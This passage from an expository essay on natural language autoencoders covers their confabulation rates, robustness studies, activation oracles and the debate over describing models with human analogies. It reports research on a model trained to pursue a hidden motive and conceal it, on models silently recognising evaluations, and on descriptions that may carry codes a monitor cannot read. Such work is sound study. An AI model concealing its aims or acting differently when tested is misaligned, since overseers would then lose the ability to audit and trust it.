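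A second experiment avoids that problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward. This edit only replaced one word with another, and neither was a number, but the resulting Δ made odd answers more common than a random change of direction did. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice, but they argue that it could represent the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs rather than a belief about rewards. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers found it hard to reproduce on the public version of the model.

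### From Russian replies to faulty training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The descriptions of its activations referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", which suggests that the word was not the cue. In all five conversations the researchers examined, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the reply began and hardly ever mentioned another foreign language.

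The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language, which would have taught the model to look for hints of the user's "real" language. They later found such examples.

This may be the paper's most convincing case, because the faulty data exist independently of the autoencoder. It also shows how a description can be faithful to the model without being supported by the text. Nothing in the message established that the user spoke Russian, but a description that called the user Russian would apparently have been right about the model.

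An auditing test gave more systematic evidence. The researchers used a variant of Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had trained to have a hidden motive. Made-up documents had taught it that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, share 52 odd preferences, such as one for chocolate in recipes. It was then trained to satisfy many of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents had to find the motive behind its odd behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, agents with the autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without the autoencoder succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

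That is a clear improvement, but from a very low base. It also depended on the layer. The successful autoencoder read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a relevant feature. Explanations from autoencoders for a later layer included individual preferences but never the common motive. In a real audit, nobody would know in advance which layer to read. The agents also did well without the autoencoder when they could search the made-up documents directly.

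Anthropic also uses the descriptions to check whether a model recognises that it is being tested without saying so. The descriptions indicated that it did on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. When researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, the rate usually fell. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activations might only reflect how artificial a prompt looks, in which case the rewriting would also lower the rate.

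Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as a source of hypotheses and checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld point out that such checks are easiest for ordinary behaviour, where researchers can search the training data or intervene on the model. They are hardest for hidden aims and deception, which are among the main reasons for wanting such a tool.

### Invented details

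Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how much of the verbalizer's output is made up. They ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary texts, including one about Korean historical records, and had a smaller Claude model split each description into claims and check them against the original text.

| Kind of claim | Example | Share true of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The content concerns records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
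| Entity | The text mentions a historical figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Most of the false claims were at least related to the text's subject. For example, one description named a well-known Korean chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more often true, so the researchers trusted repeated themes more than single details.

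They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, yet the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Šekrst and Geld note that deleting a false claim related to the text also did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. We would expect this if words help the reconstructor by indicating the right region of activation space, whether or not the sentence containing them is true.

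In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found a worse trend. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more useful for answering questions about the text but also contained more unsupported claims. In the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, between 76% and 93% of claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. Even so, another model that saw only the descriptions could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

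These results are compatible because a false claim can still be informative. If a text mentions one Korean king and the description names another, a reader can learn the country, period and subject from the wrong name.

### Starting from false descriptions

A robustness study from July 2026 tested how much the truth of the descriptions depends on the warm start. The researchers trained several autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and varied only the summaries that Claude wrote for the warm start.

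In the first experiment, the researchers ended every summary with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", after the Roman senator Cato. The verbalizer learned to add it to every description, but the main training removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps. The descriptions had a length limit, and a sentence that never changes gives the reconstructor no information about the activation. The researchers then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the text of the summaries. After 200 steps of the main training, only 0.6% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage.

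False statements lasted much better. The researchers asked Claude to identify what a model would need to track, then write related but false statements instead. For an advertisement about a Latin American textile workshop, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. After the warm start, the false version explained 0.33 of the variance, compared with 0.61 for the normal version. The main training almost closed this gap.

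| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the text after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the text after training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

At the end of training, 99.3% of the second autoencoder's claims about the text were false, but it rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, normal autoencoder. Training made the second autoencoder's descriptions slightly more accurate and the normal one's much less accurate.

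We therefore can't use the reconstruction score to judge whether an autoencoder's descriptions are true. Anthropic's own results also suggest this, since the Opus 4.6 autoencoder explained only 0.61 of the variance but made far more true claims than either version for Qwen. In a quick follow-up, one of the researchers tried a warm start in which the verbalizer learned to quote the last 64 tokens of the text. Its descriptions read like loose imitations of the original passage, and the autoencoder explained 0.67 of the variance, the same as a newly trained normal one.

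The study used only one small, fairly old model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic had used for that model. Larger models may be harder to mislead in this way, or may describe their activations more accurately from the start. But one case is enough to show that the reconstruction score can be high even when the descriptions are almost entirely false.

### Why false descriptions can work

The researchers proposed two explanations. The first is that a few true words account for most of the effect. Claude's summaries end with a paragraph on the last token, and Claude usually quoted that token correctly even when told to make everything false. For a text that broke off partway through the word "exercise", both autoencoders correctly produced the ending "exer", though nearly everything else they added was wrong.

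*some observations about nla explanations* found, in an experiment on Gemma 3 12B, that removing that last paragraph damaged the reconstruction far more than removing the other two together. The robustness study also trained an autoencoder on the last paragraphs alone, which explained 0.67 of the variance. However, *nla thought anchors*, which looked at how descriptions change as a model approaches its answer, found that the first sentence mattered most. How much the last paragraph matters may therefore depend on the task or the model.

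The second explanation is that Claude's false claims follow a pattern that depends on the text it reads, so they can carry information about that text. For example, the false claim about Portuguese fishing villages was still about the origins of a craft. The pattern could also be less obvious. The researchers compare this to experiments in which a model with a favourite animal produced lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers acquired the same favourite.

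Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can rule out such patterns. Suppose a verbalizer correctly describes texts about cooking, law and football. We then make it write "law" for cooking, "football" for law and "cooking" for football, and make the reconstructor reverse the swap first. The reconstructed activations are the same as before, so the score is unchanged, but a person who reads the descriptions gets every subject wrong.

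Small experiments show that training can produce conventions like this. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained autoencoders on stories and market scenes made from templates, so that the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to rely on some false wording. When Dingeto replaced that reconstructor with one trained separately, most of the false wording no longer helped reconstruction, while true claims still did.

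The autoencoders that Anthropic trained seem to depend much less on private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and found that reconstruction got only slightly worse. It should have dropped more if the descriptions contained a code that relied on particular words. Dingeto tested the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B by changing one claim at a time, and found that the reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of the specific claims. The test misses many cases, so the real share is probably higher. But paraphrasing the whole description made reconstruction only a little worse, while hiding its content words made it much worse, which suggests that the reconstructor mostly uses the general subject.

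For normal autoencoders, the first explanation has more support if we extend it from the last token to the general subject of the text. Nobody has yet determined which explanation applies to the autoencoder that began with false descriptions. One test would be to give its descriptions to a reconstructor trained on true ones. If the score stayed high, the few true words would be enough for reconstruction, but if it fell sharply, the autoencoder must have relied on a pattern of its own.

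### What a reader can learn

A description of an activation might help someone choose between two accounts of what a model is doing, even if the description has many errors. Denamganaï tested this with conversations from two open models. For each conversation, a language model wrote one true account and several false ones that differed from it in one or two claims. A judge ranked the accounts using only the description of an activation. A score of 0% means the description helped no more than one from the wrong conversation, and 100% means the ranking was perfect.

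Methods that used the descriptions were good at finding the right conversation, scoring 58% to 74% for Qwen, but much worse at distinguishing the true account from similar false ones. For that task, a language model acting as judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with at least 92% when it read the conversation itself. This is consistent with the autoencoder's training loss, which rewards descriptions that help reconstruct the activation but doesn't reward them for ruling out similar false accounts.

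Descriptions are most valuable for information that a reader can't get from the conversation itself. Denamganaï therefore tested whether a judge could tell from the descriptions that a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A simple probe could detect this in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges recovered little of the information from them.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report a more encouraging result. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess the native language of an essay's writer, the period of a piece of prose, or the age group of a blogger. With almost every wording of the question, it guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The text must contain at least as much information as the descriptions, but Qwen apparently couldn't use all of it when asked directly.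 Given only the text, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen, so an auditor with access to a stronger model might not need the descriptions for questions like these.

Claims about a model's reasoning are harder to test than claims about its input. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description with two parts: the activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to identify the activation. If so, we could replace the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only as much as the new words changed the rebuilt activation. An intervention could distinguish the two claims, because they predict different changes in the model's behaviour.

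### Rewarding truth as well as reconstruction

An obvious remedy is to reward true claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude check each description against the text and several possible continuations, and added its verdict to the reward. When they did this throughout training, false claims became rarer mainly because the descriptions became vague. For an announcement about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary verbalizer invented links to Berkeley and to Loyola in Chicago, while the one rewarded for accuracy described an "academic event or presentation announcement", which is less likely to be false but much less informative.

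Adding the reward only for the last 50 of 550 steps worked better. Accuracy rose substantially, and the descriptions became only slightly vaguer. But the judge could check only claims about the text and its likely continuation. Claims about the model's reasoning didn't affect the reward, so the method doesn't directly make them more reliable.

Longer training doesn't solve the problem either. Results on every test that Bazzani and Mossing tracked improved during the first 100 steps. After that, some kept improving while others got worse, including those on a test for signs of how the model had solved a maths problem. The reconstruction score kept rising, perhaps because details that helped rebuild the activation had displaced details that would help an auditor.

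Lek and colleagues instead changed the reconstruction task so that the reconstructor learns the whole range of activations that fit a description. This can reward partial information that doesn't improve a single guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but the average of east and west is zero, so a reconstructor that has to make a single guess does no better than it would without the description. On three models, the change reduced the share of contradicted or unsupported claims from 78–84% to 61–73%, while the descriptions remained about as useful. We might expect the share to stay high, since the method never compares the description with the text.

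### Activation oracles and labels for neurons

An activation oracle is a language model that takes an activation and a researcher's question, such as which language a text is in, and answers the question. With a natural language autoencoder, by contrast, the researcher doesn't choose what the verbalizer describes. The oracle learns from examples with known answers. For instance, researchers may give a model secret instructions, record its activations during a conversation, and train the oracle to answer questions about those instructions.

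Asking the oracle a question is convenient, but the question also gives it a hint. If we ask whether a model represents its user as Russian, the oracle may produce a reasonable guess without using the activation much. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think a mention of Russian is stronger evidence when nobody has asked about it. They also trained their own oracles and found that small changes in wording could shift scores by about ten percentage points. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

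Oracles need examples with known answers, while autoencoders need none except Claude's summaries for the warm start. But neither method is clearly more accurate. In Denamganaï's test with closely matched accounts, the judge scored 19% with an oracle's answers, still far below its score with the conversation itself.

OpenAI labeled GPT-2's neurons with an older method, introduced by Bills and colleagues in 2023. Each label describes one neuron across many texts, while a natural language autoencoder describes thousands of numbers at one point in one text. Šekrst and Geld point out that even if another model can predict a neuron's activations from its label, the label may describe only something that usually accompanies what the neuron detects.

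But one advantage of the older test is that the model that makes the predictions was not trained with the one that writes the labels, so the two could not have developed a private code. If a label describes a cooking neuron as a law neuron, the predictions will be poor.

That independence makes reconstruction much harder. The research group EleutherAI tried to rebuild a layer of Gemma 2 9B from written labels for the features of a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder had about 131,000 features, of which around 50 were active at a time. A language model that read the labels identified fewer than half of the active features and wrongly marked about 10% of the inactive ones as active, which amounted to some 13,000 false positives. A natural language autoencoder avoids this problem by training its reader, but we then no longer know whether the reader takes the words in their ordinary sense.

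Verbalizers can also be combined with sparse autoencoders. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave a verbalizer the direction of a single sparse autoencoder feature instead of a whole activation. The verbalizer sometimes produced a sensible label that matched the texts on which the feature was most active. Lin and Chanin don't know why this works and warn against relying on it, but the label can be checked against those texts, which are found without using the verbalizer.

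## The objection that analogy replaces the thing explained

Many of the descriptions that natural language autoencoders produce are false, but another objection would apply even if they were all true. Suppose someone reads that a model is "planning a rhyme". They know what it is like to plan a rhyme, but they know almost nothing about the thousands of numbers that the phrase describes. If they then wonder whether the model might switch to a different rhyme halfway through the line, they can't work out the answer from the numbers, so they reason from what a poet would do. Their answer will be right only if the model resembles a poet in that respect, and they have no way to tell whether it does. The description may therefore make them more confident about the model without helping them understand it.

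If this objection is right, more accurate descriptions won't solve the problem, because it comes from using familiar terms at all. We would have to learn the mathematics directly instead of translating it.

### Dijkstra on radical novelty

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued this about computers in general in a 1988 talk, *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*. People usually cope with new things by comparing them to old ones, and Dijkstra accepted that this works reasonably well when change is gradual. He argued that it fails when there is a sharp break with the past, which he called a radical novelty, because past experience is then irrelevant and metaphors become "more misleading than illuminating". He advised approaching a radical novelty with a blank mind and refusing to link it to anything familiar. He compared this to learning a foreign language that can't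 be translated into one's native language, and thought that anyone who had learned quantum mechanics would know what he meant.

Dijkstra gave two reasons why computers are radically new. The first is scale. A half-hour computation made up of microsecond steps spans a ratio of about a billion, and programmers have to deal with all of it themselves, whereas we understand a town by dividing it into neighbourhoods, streets, buildings and bricks, with different specialists for each level. The second is that programs are discrete, so changing a single bit can have drastic effects. This means we can't assume that a program that works in two extreme cases also works in the cases between them, as we can with a hammer that works on the smallest and largest nails.

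Many of Dijkstra's examples concern misleading words. He repeats a story about an oil company that believed its Pascal programs didn't last as long as its Fortran programs because Pascal "was not maintained", as if programs wore out like cars. He objected to calling an error a "bug" because the word makes a wrong program sound almost correct. He particularly disliked talk of programs wanting, knowing or believing things, and suggested that universities fine people for it. People act in time, so these words encourage programmers to imagine a program running step by step. He wanted them to reason instead about the program's text, which covers every possible run.

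He illustrated the difference with a puzzle about an 8 × 8 board with two opposite corners removed, which leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes cover them if each domino covers two adjacent squares? Trying every arrangement would take a very long time, but colouring the squares like a chessboard shows that no arrangement works. Opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes can cover only 31 of each.

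The proof also shows that using a familiar object can be harmless. Almost everyone knows what a chessboard looks like, and the proof relies on this. But it uses only one property of a chessboard, that adjacent squares have different colours, and it states that property explicitly. Readers who follow the proof therefore have no reason to bring in anything else they know about chess, such as where the pieces go.

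Dijkstra's talk is best known for his views on teaching, which are a separate matter. He wanted first-year students to prove their programs correct, using a language that no computer on campus could run, so they wouldn't be tempted to test them. Guzdial replies in *Dijkstra Was Wrong About ‘Radical Novelty’* that people learn by connecting new experiences to old ones, so learning with a blank mind is probably impossible. That is a good reason to use metaphors with beginners, but it doesn't settle whether metaphors describe computers accurately, because a metaphor can help someone start learning and still give them a false picture.

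### How well the argument fits neural networks

Dijkstra assumed that a program is a formula that someone derives from a precise statement of what it should do. Neural networks don't fit this description, often because nobody could state their task precisely. Researchers could prove things about the network that picks the largest of four numbers because "largest" has an exact definition, but "picture of a cat" has none.

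The argument that programs are discrete is also weaker for networks. A small change to one weight usually changes a network's output only slightly, and training relies on this. In this respect a network is more like a hammer than like the programs Dijkstra had in mind. But *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) points out that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a language model's response.

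Scale is an even bigger problem than it was in 1988, and networks add a difficulty that Dijkstra didn't discuss. Programmers choose the parts of an ordinary program and can say what each part is for, but nobody chose the parts of a trained network. There is therefore a good case that networks are a radical novelty, though partly for different reasons. Dijkstra could offer logic and proof in place of analogy, but it is less clear what language we should learn for networks. Someone who rejected every analogy for a large language model would have little to work with today except its weights and activations.

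### Names that assume what they should prove

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, made a narrower complaint about the names AI researchers gave to parts of their programs. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces the best-known passage, which Melanie Mitchell had quoted in an essay on fallacies about AI. McDermott wrote that a programmer who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question and will probably mislead himself most of all. In McDermott's view, the programmer should call it "G0034" and see whether he can convince anyone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

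We can try this on explanations of neural networks. If we rename the "clock" in the account of modular addition "G0034", we lose nothing important, because the account is a formula that we can test against the network. But if we remove "planned" from "Claude planned to rhyme with 'rabbit'", much less remains. Researchers found that changing an activation before the second line of the poem could change that line's last word. Anything more that "planned" suggests would need further evidence.

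Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, found the same habit in more recent papers, which use names such as "curiosity", "fear", "thought vectors" and the "consciousness prior". These terms have technical definitions but also everyday connotations that nobody has argued for. Once such a term is established, later papers will confuse readers whether they keep it or replace it.

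Suggestive names can also hide a lack of progress. "Reading comprehension" was once a grand challenge for AI, but the phrase came to mean accurate predictions on particular datasets. Researchers found that 73% of the questions in one dataset of news passages could be answered from a single sentence. Lipton and Steinhardt also criticise the claim that a system classified skin cancer at "dermatologist level". Dermatologists have to deal with varied and changing circumstances, whereas the system was accurate only on images like those it was trained on.

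Lipton and Steinhardt accept some uses of analogy. They praise the paper that introduced dropout, a way of training networks, for how it handles a comparison with sexual reproduction. The paper speculates at length but keeps the comparison in a section called "Motivation", so readers can ignore it without missing any evidence. Lipton and Steinhardt also warn that equations can make a vague or weak argument look rigorous, a problem they call "mathiness", so replacing words with symbols doesn't guarantee accuracy. The paper that introduced Adam, a popular training algorithm, included a theorem that it may not have needed, and other researchers later found that the proof was wrong.

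Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human terms were common in work on language models and becoming more common. They think these terms are often useful but can narrow the research. For example, the terms may lead people to assume that a model has to reason in natural language, or that tests written for people are suitable for models.

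Researchers can also use a loaded word while denying that they mean it, which *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) calls strategic polysemy. One example is an influential paper on chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The authors acknowledged that "reasoning" might not be the right word for what the model does, but they wrote in the title that the method "elicits reasoning".

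### Bias in pictures

Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, argues that researchers have already interpreted a picture of what a neuron responds to before anyone looks at it, even though the picture may seem more objective than a word. They interpret it in two ways. First, they reduce a space with very many dimensions to the two or three that people can see. Second, searching for the image that activates a neuron most strongly often produces meaningless noise, so they change the search to favour images that look natural. The resulting picture shows the neuron's response in terms of things people recognise, even if the neuron doesn't detect those things.

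Offert calls a model's internal states "non-concepts", because they have no intuitive equivalent in the world and we can describe them only in terms of other things. His example is a program that represents each word as a point and answers questions such as "what is to woman as king is to man?" Suppose king is at (3, 1), man at (1, 1) and woman at (1, 4). Then

king − man + woman = (3, 4)

There may be no word at (3, 4). If queen is at (3.2, 3.7) and princess at (2.4, 4.3), the program will list queen first and princess second, but neither word is exactly at the point it calculated. These coordinates are invented. Real programs use far more dimensions but have the same problem.

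Offert's other example is Yahoo's filter for detecting pornographic images. The researcher Gabriel Goh generated images that the filter scored as least pornographic, and they showed hills, streams and other pleasant scenery. Goh suspected that the training set included such pictures as examples of acceptable content. Offert concludes that we introduce human bias when we represent a non-concept, such as "not pornography", by a positive concept, such as a landscape. That seems right about the training data, but it is an odd argument against visualisation, because Goh used visualisation to find the bias.

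The argument about natural-looking images is stronger. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) reports that people found some generated images intuitive but couldn't match others to any concept they understood. The study found real photographs more helpful. Offert recommends showing many images instead of one, which at least makes it harder to mistake a single picture for the neuron's meaning.

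### Perhaps there is no short explanation

A more pessimistic objection is that any explanation a person could read, whatever words or pictures it uses, might describe something simpler than the model. People use machine learning mostly for problems that nobody has been able to solve with a short list of rules. A model's answer may depend on thousands of weak clues, so an accurate account might have to be about as long as the model.

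Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* links this worry to the vision scientist David Marr, who wrote in 1977 that some phenomena result from many simultaneous processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description". Marr thought we cannot hope to fully understand such a phenomenon when it is too complex.

The small arithmetic networks are clear exceptions, because a few lines of trigonometry describe most of what their weights do. But researchers had given them a task that already had a short description. We don't know how much of a language model can be summarised this way. It also matters who has to understand the summary. No single person understands all of modern physics, but we still say that physicists understand it, because specialists understand the parts and can check one another's work. Specialists might come to understand a large network in a similar way, even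 if no account of it would satisfy an ordinary reader.

### What an analogy can predict

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher Mary Hesse gave scientists a way to use an analogy without being misled by it. She compares gas molecules to billiard balls. Both move and collide, so these properties belong to the positive analogy. Billiard balls are coloured and molecules aren't, so colour belongs to the negative analogy. If we don't yet know whether molecules share a property of billiard balls, that property belongs to the neutral analogy. Hesse thought the neutral analogy was the most valuable part, because each property in it suggests a prediction that scientists can test.

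Here is how we might divide up the claim that a language model plans its rhymes.

| A person planning a rhyme | The language model | Kind of analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Has the rhyme in mind before starting the line | An activation before the line influences the rhyme | Positive, at least in part |
| Can remember the plan the next day | Its weights don't change as it writes, so it keeps nothing unless someone saves the text | Negative |
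| Compares several rhymes and rejects some | Unknown | Neutral |
| Chooses earlier words to suit the rhyme | Unknown | Neutral |
| Drops the plan if the line goes wrong | Unknown | Neutral |
| Can truthfully say what the plan was | Unknown | Neutral |

Researchers could test each of the last four. For example, when the "rabbit" became a "mouse", the adjective also changed, from "starving" to "ferocious". We would expect this if the model chooses earlier words to suit the rhyme, but one line of verse is very weak evidence. To test whether the model can drop a plan, researchers could insert a few words mid-line that make the intended rhyme awkward.

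This is a good answer to Dijkstra. The word "plans" suggests experiments that nobody would have thought of if the activation had been called G0034. But the answer works only if people keep track of what is still unknown. Someone who hears only "the model plans" will probably treat the whole table as positive.

The same method shows where the word "circuit" can mislead. The parts of a circuit in a neural network, like those of an electronic circuit, pass signals along fixed connections, and we can remove one to see what stops working. But an electronic device normally has one wiring diagram, while the tiny XOR network that Méloux and colleagues studied had 85 working circuits. Talking about "the circuit" for a task therefore suggests that there is only one, when there may be several.

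Comparing interpretability to biology makes some sense, because nobody designed the parts of a cell or a trained network. Most of the differences make networks easier to study, since researchers can read every number in a network and repeat an experiment exactly. But Hewitt and colleagues see a discouraging precedent in biology, where mapping every connection in the nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*, hasn't been enough to understand it.

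"Thinks" is the hardest word to assess. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), models can generalise systematically, learn from examples in a prompt and reason in several steps, but they have no body, don't keep learning from experience and lack the stable internal state that humanlike understanding would need. The paper therefore rejects the claims that models think like humans and that they understand nothing.

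Some researchers prefer to qualify the human word. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Yildirim and Paul's term "instrumental knowledge" for statistical connections that allow useful predictions without a grounded understanding of the world. But avoiding human words can also mislead. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues that many strongly anti-anthropomorphic views depend on misconceptions about human cognition and AI. People who hear that a model "just predicts the next word" may compare it to the suggestions on a phone keyboard, which is also an analogy and probably a worse one.

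### False but useful simplifications

Scientists often use descriptions that they know are false. The textbook formula for how long a pendulum of length L takes to swing back and forth is

T = 2π√(L/g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula treats the force pulling the pendulum back as exactly proportional to its angle, which is never quite true. If the pendulum swings 10 degrees to each side, the formula is wrong by about 0.2%. At 90 degrees, the real time is about 18% longer. Philosophers call such a deliberate simplification an idealisation, and few people would deny that the formula helps us understand pendulums.

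Páez makes a similar case for simplified accounts of machine learning models in *Axe the X in XAI*. He thinks a scientific explanation has to be true, so a surrogate can't be one. A story about artificial neurons sending each other signals can't be one either, because the process is purely mathematical and the causal language is only an analogy. But he thinks false accounts can still help people understand. He says a surrogate only has to be "true enough" for its purpose, a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. He would therefore drop the word "explainable" and call the goal "understandable AI".

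Part of Páez's argument is unconvincing. He claims that we can't truthfully explain a deep network's predictions because we can't verify which weights it uses. But anyone with a copy of the network can look them up, even though many other sets of weights might have worked equally well.

Páez's account of understanding doesn't depend on that claim. He holds that people understand something when they can use what they know about it to work out what would happen if things were different, or to repair the system, improve it or exploit its weaknesses. He uses the philosopher Henk de Regt's example of a student who knows that carbon dioxide causes global warming but has no idea how. The student can correctly name the cause but can't answer a follow-up question.

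We can test this objection by asking people to predict what the model will do in cases where it differs from the familiar thing used to explain it. If the explanation taught them only about the familiar thing, they should make mistakes in these cases, so correct predictions would show that they had learned something about the model.

The results so far are not encouraging. In one study that Páez cites, heat maps barely helped people predict what an image network would do with new images. In another, participants who saw only statements about how a system's advice would have changed in a different situation did no better than those who saw no explanation. Participants who saw rules got better at identifying the factor that had decided a case, but not at predicting the system's advice in new situations.

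Physicists can calculate how wrong the pendulum formula is at any angle, so they know when to stop using it. We can also measure the error of the linear surrogate for a simple function near the point it describes. But nobody can calculate how wrong it is to say that a model plans, so the defence of idealisation is much stronger for simplified mathematics than for metaphors.

### Explaining a machine by its beliefs and aims

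Zerilli defends the kind of language that Dijkstra wanted to fine people for. He relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways to predict what something will do. To predict a chess computer's move from the physical stance, we would calculate the flow of electrons through its parts. From the design stance, we would work through its program. From the intentional stance, we assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, rank the twenty or thirty legal moves from best to worst, and expect it to choose one of the top four. This prediction is less precise but takes far less work.

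Zerilli doesn't think that machines literally have beliefs and desires, but he doesn't think the words are mere metaphors either. In his view, something in the machine can play the same role when we predict its behavior that a belief plays when we predict a person's. If a town council bans tall buildings, residents want to know what its members were trying to achieve, and scans of the members' brains wouldn't help. Zerilli argues that the same kind of reason is often enough when a machine makes the decision. In the experiment with huskies and wolves, it is enough to learn that the model "believed" snow indicated a wolf, which anyone can see is a bad reason for classifying an animal as one.

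He sets limits to this approach. We need a deeper explanation if the one based on beliefs doesn't reliably predict what the system does, if the system malfunctions, or if its reason is a strange correlation that nobody can assess. His main concern is whether a decision was justified, and the argument is fairly persuasive for that purpose.

An explanation that predicts a model's output without describing how the model works is less useful to someone who wants to change the decision. Rudin objects to explanations that cite race when a model that predicts reoffending doesn't use it. Zerilli agrees that they would be somewhat misleading, but thinks they would still be valuable if they predicted the scores accurately. A defendant who believed such an explanation might persuade a court to order that the model ignore race, but the score would stay the same because the model already ignores it.

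Zerilli also assumes that machine learning systems are too simple to have deceptive motives. That was reasonable for the systems he had in mind, which sort cases into categories. It isn't a safe assumption for language models, since researchers have trained a version of Claude to pursue an aim and conceal it. Someone who accepted that model's apparent aim might have predicted most of its answers correctly and still missed its hidden aim. The example also counts in favour of the intentional stance, because "it has a hidden aim" is an explanation in terms of aims, and it was more useful to the researchers than a list of weights would have been. Finding the right aim is difficult, and ordinary conversations may not provide enough evidence.

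### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues agree with Dijkstra that our existing words aren't good enough, but they want to add new words rather than abandon ordinary language. Their premise is that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. For example, researchers found strategies in the chess program AlphaZero that were new to human players, and taught them to four of the world's best grandmasters.

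A new word can also remind us that we don't fully understand something. In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron whose activation roughly tracked whether text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". That name encourages people to assume it detects what we mean by sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would write "sentiment" with a small M for "machine" beside it, to show that what the neuron detects probably differs from what we mean. A new word might also be convenient. If we described a house at length every time we mentioned one, we couldn't easily form words like "houseboat".

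In the experiments, researchers added a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only that word's embedding. They trained it on pairs of responses, one that fitted the word's intended meaning and one that didn't.

One word was meant to produce variety. The model, an early version of Google's Gemma, had to guess a number from 1 to 9, over and over. Someone who guessed at random would find the number within ten tries with probability

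1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69

But Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 tries its chance of success was only about 20%. When the prompt contained the new word, its guesses varied more and it was much more likely to find the number.

Another experiment went in the opposite direction, trying to learn a concept from the model. Gemma scored its own responses, and the researchers trained a word to mean whatever distinguished the high-scoring ones. Gemma scored responses 3.8 out of 5 on average when the researchers asked for "extremely" good ones in this sense, and 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. One request for a bad tiramisu recipe produced a refusal, which fits the low scores Gemma often gave its own refusals. This tendency is a real finding about the model, but the researchers could also have discovered it by reading the scores.

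A later study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a model could explain its new words. The researchers trained words for seven simple ideas, such as flattery and short answers, and measured how far each word moved the model's responses from their normal style towards the training examples. Then they replaced each word with an explanation based on what the model had said about it.

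| What the researchers put in the prompt | Average share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| The new word | 92% |
| A long description based on the model's answers | 83% |
| The best single synonym the model gave | 39% |
| The first synonym it gave | 25% |

The long descriptions worked nearly as well as the words themselves, so Dijkstra's untranslatable language wasn't necessary, at least for these ideas. The synonyms were less reliable, and some were very strange. For a word that produced one-sentence answers, the model gave the synonym "lack". When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. No English speaker would understand "lack" this way. An ordinary word can therefore reliably affect a model and still mislead the person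 reading it, just as a false description can be good enough to reconstruct an activation.

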